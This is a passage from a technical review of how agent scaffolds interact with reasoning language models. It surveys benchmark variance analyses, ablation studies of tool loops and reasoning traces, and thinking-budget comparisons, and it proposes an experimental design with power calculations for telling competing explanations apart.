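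### How much belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

If scaffolds often helped one model and hurt another, the particular pairing should explain much of the variation between agents' scores. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated its share from public coding leaderboards. His statistical model writes the log-odds that an agent solves task $j$ as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_{ms} - b_j$$

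where $\mu_m$ is the contribution of the language model, $\gamma_s$ that of the scaffold, $\delta_{ms}$ whatever is particular to the pairing, and $b_j$ the difficulty of the task.

Across all 166 usable runs of SWE-bench Verified, 53% of the variation in ability came from the model, 38% from the scaffold and 9% from the pairing of the two. These shares are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, their effects can't be separated.

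Bulut therefore also looked at runs whose models and scaffolds both appeared in several combinations:

| Benchmark | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The SWE-bench figures are still imprecise, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share. The Terminal-Bench figures, which rest on more runs and repeated attempts at each task, suggest that a model that does well in one scaffold usually does well in others. For Terminal-Bench runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared elsewhere, Bulut could predict the score to within 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 points using only the average of the same model's other runs.

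A small share of the variance can still matter to someone choosing a scaffold. The models on these leaderboards range from very weak to very strong, so they account for most of the variation. On Terminal-Bench, the model-scaffold pairing term had a standard deviation of 0.31 in log-odds, or about 8 percentage points for an agent that solves half the tasks. Some of that is noise, because the term also includes differences between reruns, scaffold versions and numbers of attempts.

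Data errors can also inflate the variance of the pairing term. Bulut found two runs whose task files marked nearly every task as failed, although their reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Including these runs would have made the variance more than five times as large.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyze the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data and seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do. But they first adjust for the benchmark and the cost of each run. Better models often cost more, so adjusting for cost can remove much of the difference between models. Their result concerns accuracy at a given cost, while Bulut's concerns accuracy alone. The effects of scaffolds and benchmarks are also hard to separate in these data, because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

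The same change of scaffold can raise some models' accuracy and lower others', as happened on GAIA when models moved from a general scaffold to one built for research questions. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, however, a specialized scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how well model rankings carry over between scaffolds. Their measure is 1 when two scaffolds put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across the benchmarks they studied. Adding tasks would do little to reduce uncertainty that comes from testing only two or three scaffolds. A ranking of reasoning and ordinary models in one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking in another.

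None of these analyses can show whether scaffolds hurt reasoning models. Every run on these leaderboards used a scaffold, so there is no baseline without one. Hardy and colleagues also treat each effort setting as a separate model, which mixes the effect of thinking with differences between models.

### Comparisons by METR and on GAIA

In February 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, compared specialized coding harnesses with its own scaffolds. It measured time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that an agent can complete about half the time. METR's own scaffolds were a ReAct loop and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has an adviser suggest a strategy, several actors propose actions and several raters choose among them.

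Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex harness beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its result.

Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own model families, so a better fit doesn't always produce a measurable gain. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview and considers it suited to reasoning models in general, so it is a counterexample to the idea that these models need the simplest possible scaffold. Preliminary measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct and that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct.

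METR's transcripts contain a case that resembles the conflict view. In Claude Code, whose prompts encourage to-do lists, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step, but submitted it anyway. Since Claude Code did no worse overall, such cases were either rare or offset by other benefits. METR didn't vary thinking, so we can't tell from its results whether reasoning made the model more or less likely to stick to the plan.

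*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly tested whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model, and preregistered its predictions. Five models answered 139 GAIA questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting.

Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold. The scaffold's effect differed between models (p < 0.0001 in every version of the analysis), but not in the predicted direction. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles, the largest difference in the study. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the scaffolds.

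The size of the gap for Opus is uncertain. An error in Anthropic's web tool interrupted many of the Opus runs, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. The gap is 28 points without those runs and 14 points if they are counted as failures. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so comparing it with the other scaffolds doesn't isolate the effect of their structure.

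Starace had planned to leave thinking on but turned it off for every model because the cost was unpredictable. The study still found a strong interaction between model and scaffold, so when a scaffold helps an ordinary model and hurts a reasoning model, the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

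## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

If the interaction of about −13 points between thinking and Claude Code persists in reruns and against a fair baseline, conflict, dilution, overthinking or mismatch could each explain it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one part of the setup at a time and see whether the loss changes.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists six changes an experimenter could make when a scaffold lowers a reasoning model's accuracy. For each change, it shows how each explanation predicts the drop in accuracy will be affected.

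| Change | Conflict | Dilution | Overthinking | Mismatch | Views that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace traces with neutral text of equal length | Shrinks | Stays | Shrinks | Stays or grows | Conflict and overthinking |
| Delete past traces instead of keeping them | Little change | Shrinks | Shrinks if traces contain guesses | Grows if training kept traces | Dilution and overthinking |
| Use a scaffold that repeats reasoning, not one of equal length that divides it into phases | Grows | No change | No change | No change | All but conflict |
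| Limit thinking at each step | Shrinks | Shrinks if traces are kept | Shrinks, with more tool calls | Stays or grows | All but mismatch |
| Train the model in the scaffold | Shrinks slowly, if at all | Mostly stays | Shrinks, with more tool calls | Disappears | Overthinking and mismatch |
| Restore attention to the key facts | No change | Disappears | No change | No change | All but dilution |

One experiment is to replace the reasoning trace with neutral text of the same length, such as a row of dots. The harm should disappear if it comes from a competing plan or guessed tool results in the trace, but remain if it comes from the trace's length or an unfamiliar tool format. Because the replacement also removes the benefit of reasoning, the experimenter has to make the same replacement outside the scaffold and compare how much the score changes in each setting.

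Deleting past traces should help if a long context dilutes the model's attention, or if the model has been treating its earlier guesses as facts. Deleting long traces that contain no guesses would separate these two explanations, because it should help only if attention is diluted. If the conflict explanation is right, deletion should matter little, because the model reasons afresh at every step and meets the same conflict again.

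One experiment would compare two equally long scaffolds, one that repeats the model's reasoning and one that divides that reasoning into phases. Only the conflict view predicts that the first would do more harm. Both scaffolds must offer the same tools and be equally familiar to the model, or the other views could also explain a difference.

Limiting how much the model thinks is a poor test if the experimenter looks only at scores, because three of the explanations predict higher scores. Tool calls are more informative, because only the overthinking explanation requires the model to start making useful calls that it had been skipping.

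Training the model in the scaffold should remove both bad habits and unfamiliarity, so it wouldn't distinguish overthinking from mismatch. If the conflict explanation is right, the loss should shrink only as the model gives up its old procedure, which might lower its accuracy outside the scaffold. Training can sharpen attention somewhat, but a growing context will still add text that competes for it.

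The best test of dilution is to restore attention to the key facts, either by raising their attention weights or by repeating them near the end of the prompt. Neither should help if the needed fact isn't in the context.

### The parts of a tool loop

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, took a tool loop apart by adding one piece at a time. They gave Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini problems from GSM8K and HotpotQA, most of them with distracting sentences added. The models answered under four main conditions:

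1. step by step, without tools
2. with a prompt in the format of function calling, still without tools
3. with the full calling protocol, but a dummy tool that returns nothing useful
4. with a working tool

The differences between successive conditions, in percentage points, separate the costs from the gain:

| Task | Model | Prompt format | Calling protocol | Running the tool | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
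| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

The dummy tool makes the harm from the protocol, which the study calls a "tool-use tax", look larger than it is. A model that asks a calculator for a product and gets nothing back is worse off than a model with no calculator. Adding the protocol and tool columns together avoids this problem, because the sum is the change in score from the format alone to a working tool loop. On GSM8K, that change was a loss of 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's total loss came from the prompt format, before it had any tool to call.

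The distracting sentences can't be the main cause. On the original GSM8K problems, which have no added text, the tool loop lowered the three models' scores by 39.8, 16.4 and 17.8 points. These drops are larger than their average drops across all versions, which is evidence against dilution, at least by the added sentences.

The most common failure was too little computation. The Qwen models averaged only 1.4 and 1.05 tool calls per problem, although GSM8K problems usually take several steps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier that detects when an agent is about to stop too early and makes it take another tool step. On held-out GSM8K problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. Asking the model to reflect in words after each calculation raised it further, to 74.9%. Acting too little fits the overthinking view, but more written reasoning also helped, so too much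 thinking wasn't the reason. For Qwen3-32B, the classifier added about 4 points and the reflection almost nothing.

The tool was also largely redundant on GSM8K. Of the problems that a model solved with the working tool but not with the dummy, it had solved 90% to 95% without any tool. A scaffold that mostly helps with problems the model could already solve provides little benefit to offset its drawbacks, even if nothing in it interferes with the model's reasoning.

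None of the study's conditions turns thinking on or off. GPT-4.1-mini is not a reasoning model and still lost 14 points on GSM8K, so a loss of this size can occur without reasoning training.

### Supplying the reasoning from outside

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) gave Qwen3-4B mathematics problems with increasing amounts of help: none, the first half of a reasoning trace by DeepSeek-R1, the whole trace, or the whole trace and the answer. Accuracy rose at each stage and the output became much shorter. If outside reasoning clashes with a model's own, another model's solution might be expected to hurt performance instead.

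Furuya and Tanimura also measured how much the model's hidden states (its internal numerical representations of the text) changed from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that were transforming the text most. This measure fell as they supplied more of the solution, for both correct and incorrect answers. They conclude that the supplied reasoning substitutes for internal computation.

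Substitution explains these results better than conflict does, but the test was easy for it to pass. A trace that contains most of the solution leaves the model little to reconcile, and a model with less work to do will write less. Scaffolds, by contrast, usually prescribe a procedure without carrying it out. A harder test would give the model a correct procedure that differs from the one it normally follows.

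In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) supplied reasoning that contradicted the facts. Their agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally it received a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on and off, and with past traces kept or deleted.

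One experiment used pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked, and swapped the reasoning traces between them. With its own trace, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With the trace written for the unlocked version, it did so in 43 of 114 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the trace the same changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. The model followed the supplied reasoning and mostly ignored its contradiction with the history, instead of trying to reconcile the two as the conflict explanation predicts. However, this was a clash between reasoning and facts, and a clash between two procedures might turn out differently.

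### Neutral text of equal length

Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the current trace with an equal number of dots. In 400 saved situations, they counted how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks:

| What precedes the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| Dots | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning about another history | 82% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every lock | 32% | 16% |
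| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots didn't help or clearly hurt, so the extra length mattered little in this short task. Even an accurate table of the locks was a poor replacement for the agent's own reasoning. These results explain why thinking helps in the loop, but they can't explain a loss, because thinking caused none here. In the full episodes, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts with thinking off and about 2% with it on.

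Dots may also be too mild a control for dilution. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) hides a fact, such as the secret code of a river, among either neutral padding or similar statements about other codes. The harm comes from the similar statements, as the title indicates. A real trace is full of sentences that resemble the facts of the task, so a fairer control is a trace of equal length from a different problem. That problem should use different names, or the borrowed trace could mislead the model as well as distract it. This may have happened when Qwen3-8B was given reasoning about another history, although its 82% comes from only 28 attempts.

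### Keeping and deleting past traces

Several groups have tested whether past traces help, and the answer depends on the task. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran agents to a certain point, then continued each run twice, with and without the earlier traces. On HotpotQA, deleting the traces lowered all four models' accuracy, by 9 to 23 points. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, deleting them made no clear difference to four Qwen3 models, but gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its traces and 3 with them.

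The HotpotQA results fit the mismatch view, and the gpt-oss-20b result seems to fit dilution. However, the experimenters used a custom format for gpt-oss-20b's history, so the model may have failed because its traces came back in an unfamiliar form, which would also be a mismatch.

Another experiment in the same study is a better test of dilution. Qwen3-8B worked through series of ScienceWorld tasks, either starting each one afresh or carrying over the history of the earlier ones. With traces kept, it solved 30 of 96 new tasks when starting afresh and 17 when carrying over the history. With traces deleted, it solved 26 and 13 respectively. Carrying over the history reduced the number of tasks solved by 13 in both cases. If long traces had been diluting attention, the drop should have been larger when the history included them.

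Results from other settings also vary. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping traces improved multi-turn function calling by about 2% to 5%. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), which tests conversations such as bargaining and persuasion, keeping traces lowered three of Qwen3.8-Flash's four average scores. Mouseli and Moayedi found almost no effect in eight-turn episodes, but in sixteen-turn episodes keeping traces lowered Qwen3-8B's rule-breaking rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. If dilution were the cause, keeping traces should be more harmful in longer episodes, because they accumulate more text.

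The contents of a trace may explain much of this variation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, found that deleting recent reasoning lowered an agent's score while a plan or conclusion existed only there. Once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, they could delete the reasoning without changing the final score. In a larger test on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, they removed most blocks of past reasoning, choosing the ones another model could predict best. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718.

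Old traces can also go out of date. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then an event locked it. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its earlier notes, compared with 10 when it couldn't. An experiment that only compares keeping traces with deleting them would mix the benefit of useful notes with the harm from stale ones. It also needs a condition with equally long text from another task, to separate both effects from the effect of length.

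### Restoring attention

There is good evidence that models answer more accurately when they can attend to the relevant text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Blocking attention from the answer options to the passage lowered average accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. Listing the options before the passage causes the same problem, because a token can attend only to earlier text. In such prompts, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Repeating text requires no access to a model's internals, so an experimenter could test a commercial model by repeating the key facts before each step.

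*DySCO* (2026) examined attention while a model followed a path through a long list of connections. As the context grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The attention heads that specialize in retrieval still ranked the right connection in the top 5% in most steps, but the absolute weight they gave it fell. The softmax formula predicts this pattern. DySCO uses these heads to steer attention back to the relevant text as the model writes.

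*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar within a single chain of reasoning. It shifts attention toward the overall goal and the intermediate conclusions and, based on its tests, attributes a significant part of the improvement to this shift.

These methods could help models in general, so an improvement alone wouldn't show that dilution causes the loss in a scaffold. The improvement would have to be larger with the scaffold than without it. If steering fails, the cause could still be the distance between the facts and the question, as in the tests by Du and colleagues.

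### Equal thinking budgets

Teams of agents often think more in total than a single agent, which makes comparisons between them unfair. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same maximum number of thinking tokens. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on two sets of questions that require several facts.

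One of their teams worked in sequence: a planner divided the question into steps, a separate call handled each step, and a last call combined the results. In another, two agents answered independently and then criticized each other. They also tried a single agent with extra instructions to identify ambiguities, compare interpretations and choose one before answering. The table gives average accuracy across models and question sets:

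| Total thinking budget | Single agent | Single agent with analysis steps | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 33.7% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 42.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams did better when the models could use almost no thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent did at least as well, which suggests that some of the advantage other studies credit to teams comes from extra thinking.

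The extra analysis steps resemble a scaffold that repeats the model's reasoning, and they did little harm at the largest budget. On the harder question set, they lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 27.1% to 24.8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 33.8% to 36.9%. Debate repeats the reasoning even more fully and nearly matched the single agent. The sequential team, which divides the reasoning, did worst. The conflict view and the separation result in Singh's Hotelling study both predict the reverse, that repeating the reasoning does more harm than dividing it. However, dividing the work between calls also requires passing it on in messages, which can lose information.

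Tran and Kiela use an argument from information theory to explain why the single agent should win. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ the messages that agents compute from it. The data processing inequality states that processing can't add information about the answer:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal predictor would therefore do at least as well with the full context as with the messages. Real models may not, because their computation is limited and intermediate text can make information easier to use. For example, writing a reasoning trace often raises accuracy, even though the trace is computed from the question and so, by the same inequality, can't add information about the answer.

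The budgets were upper limits, so a single agent and a team with the same budget could use different amounts of it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The team did worse even though it wrote about twice as many thinking tokens.

Tran and Kiela also damaged the context to see when a team would help. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead, though by less. If those sentences had badly diluted the single agent's attention, dividing the work should have helped more. Tran and Kiela used no tools and didn't test the teams with thinking off, so their results don't show whether thinking made the models do worse when the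 work was divided.

### Models that reason with thinking off

Turning thinking off often only moves the reasoning into the visible answer, but a four-cell comparison assumes that it stops the reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, compared with 1,729 for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of similar size. It also wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the ordinary model never did. Another language model judged that 92% to 100% of the Qwen3 models' thinking-off answers contained reasoning.

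The problem persists in newer models. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time and lowered average accuracy by about 15 points. The measured benefit of thinking therefore depends heavily on how strictly the experimenter suppresses visible reasoning.

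Scaffolds make this worse because many of them prompt the model to reason. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking turned off on 400 grid puzzles. A single call solved 15.5%. A scaffold in which some agents looked for patterns and another wrote a program solved 57.5% when it could submit two answers. The scaffold included a "think" tool, a scratchpad for reasoning. Removing it from the program-writing agent lowered the score by 5.75 points.

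Suppose a scaffold's scratchpad adds 5.75 points with thinking off and nothing with thinking on, because the model has already done the same reasoning in its trace. The interaction between thinking and the scaffold is then −5.75 points, even though the scaffold doesn't lower the score in either case. Experimenters should therefore count all the reasoning in every condition, including any in the visible answer or a scratchpad.

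Limiting thinking at each step is also hard. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) reports that inserting the marker that normally ends a trace doesn't reliably stop the reasoning, which can continue in the answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that prompts asking for shorter reasoning change the kind of reasoning a model writes as well as its length.

Training can make a model reason less when thinking is switched off. Wang, Yang and colleagues first trained a model to reason, then taught it to answer with thinking on or off, using more examples of direct answers and different questions for each mode. On MATH-500, this cut the average answer with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585 while maintaining accuracy.

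### Traces as evidence of a cause

A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so a trace containing complaints about having to follow the scaffold's phases is not conclusive evidence of conflict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested one version of this worry by replacing the chain of thought with dots. If the dots had helped as much as the words, the model could have been using the extra tokens for computation that the words didn't reveal.

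In the file-locking task, the trace as a whole clearly affected the agent's action. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about which files were locked, the decision changed in just one pair, even though a reader would probably have picked out those statements as the reason for it. To establish that a complaint about the scaffold contributed to an error, an experimenter would have to remove the complaint, let the model continue, and compare error rates with and without it over many runs.

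### A decisive design

The experiment needs an open-weight model with a thinking mode, so that the experimenter can delete traces, steer attention and train the model. It also needs tasks that the model can solve in one call, so that there is a baseline without a scaffold. Each task could come with all the documents it requires. In half of the tasks, one necessary number would come from a tool in the scaffold and from the prompt in the baseline. If overthinking is the cause, the performance loss in the scaffold should be concentrated in that half.

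The first stage tests the model with thinking on and with thinking off, in each case with no scaffold, with a scaffold that repeats reasoning, and with a scaffold of equal length that splits it across steps. People who haven't seen any scores should decide which scaffold repeats reasoning and which splits it. All six combinations should have the same generous output limit, and the experimenter should record tool calls and visible reasoning and rerun every combination.

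The number of trials depends on the size of the interaction $I$. With $n$ independent trials per cell, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the interaction,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sum p(1-p)}{I^2}$$

where the sum runs over the pass rates $p$ of the four cells being compared. At pass rates near 25%, the sum is 0.75. An interaction of 13.3 points, the size of the one in Claude Code, then needs about 330 trials per cell. A 5-point interaction needs about 2,350. The Claude Code comparison had only 90, from 45 tasks.

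Adding more tasks reduces a source of error that repeating the same tasks does not. Suppose the interaction varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points. With 45 tasks, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of $40/\sqrt{45} \approx 6$ points, however often each task is repeated. With 330 tasks, it would be 2.2 points. All cells should use the same tasks.

If a loss appears, the experimenter should first work out how much of it a ceiling effect explains. The thinking-off cells show what share of wrong answers the scaffold corrects and what share of right answers it spoils, after allowing for answers that would change on a rerun anyway. Applying those rates to the thinking-on baseline gives the loss expected from a ceiling effect alone.

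The second stage keeps thinking on and changes the scaffold that caused the loss. One version deletes past traces, another replaces them with traces of equal length from other tasks, and a third repeats the key facts before each step. For the training test, the experimenter would train two copies of the model in the same scaffold for equally long, one with thinking on and the other with thinking off. Detecting a simple difference between two versions takes about 170 trials per version if the difference is 13.3 points, and about 1,180 if it is 5. Testing whether a change helps more inside the scaffold than outside takes twice as many per version, because that is an interaction.

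Six cells of 330 trials come to about 2,000 runs, before any reruns. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 14,000.
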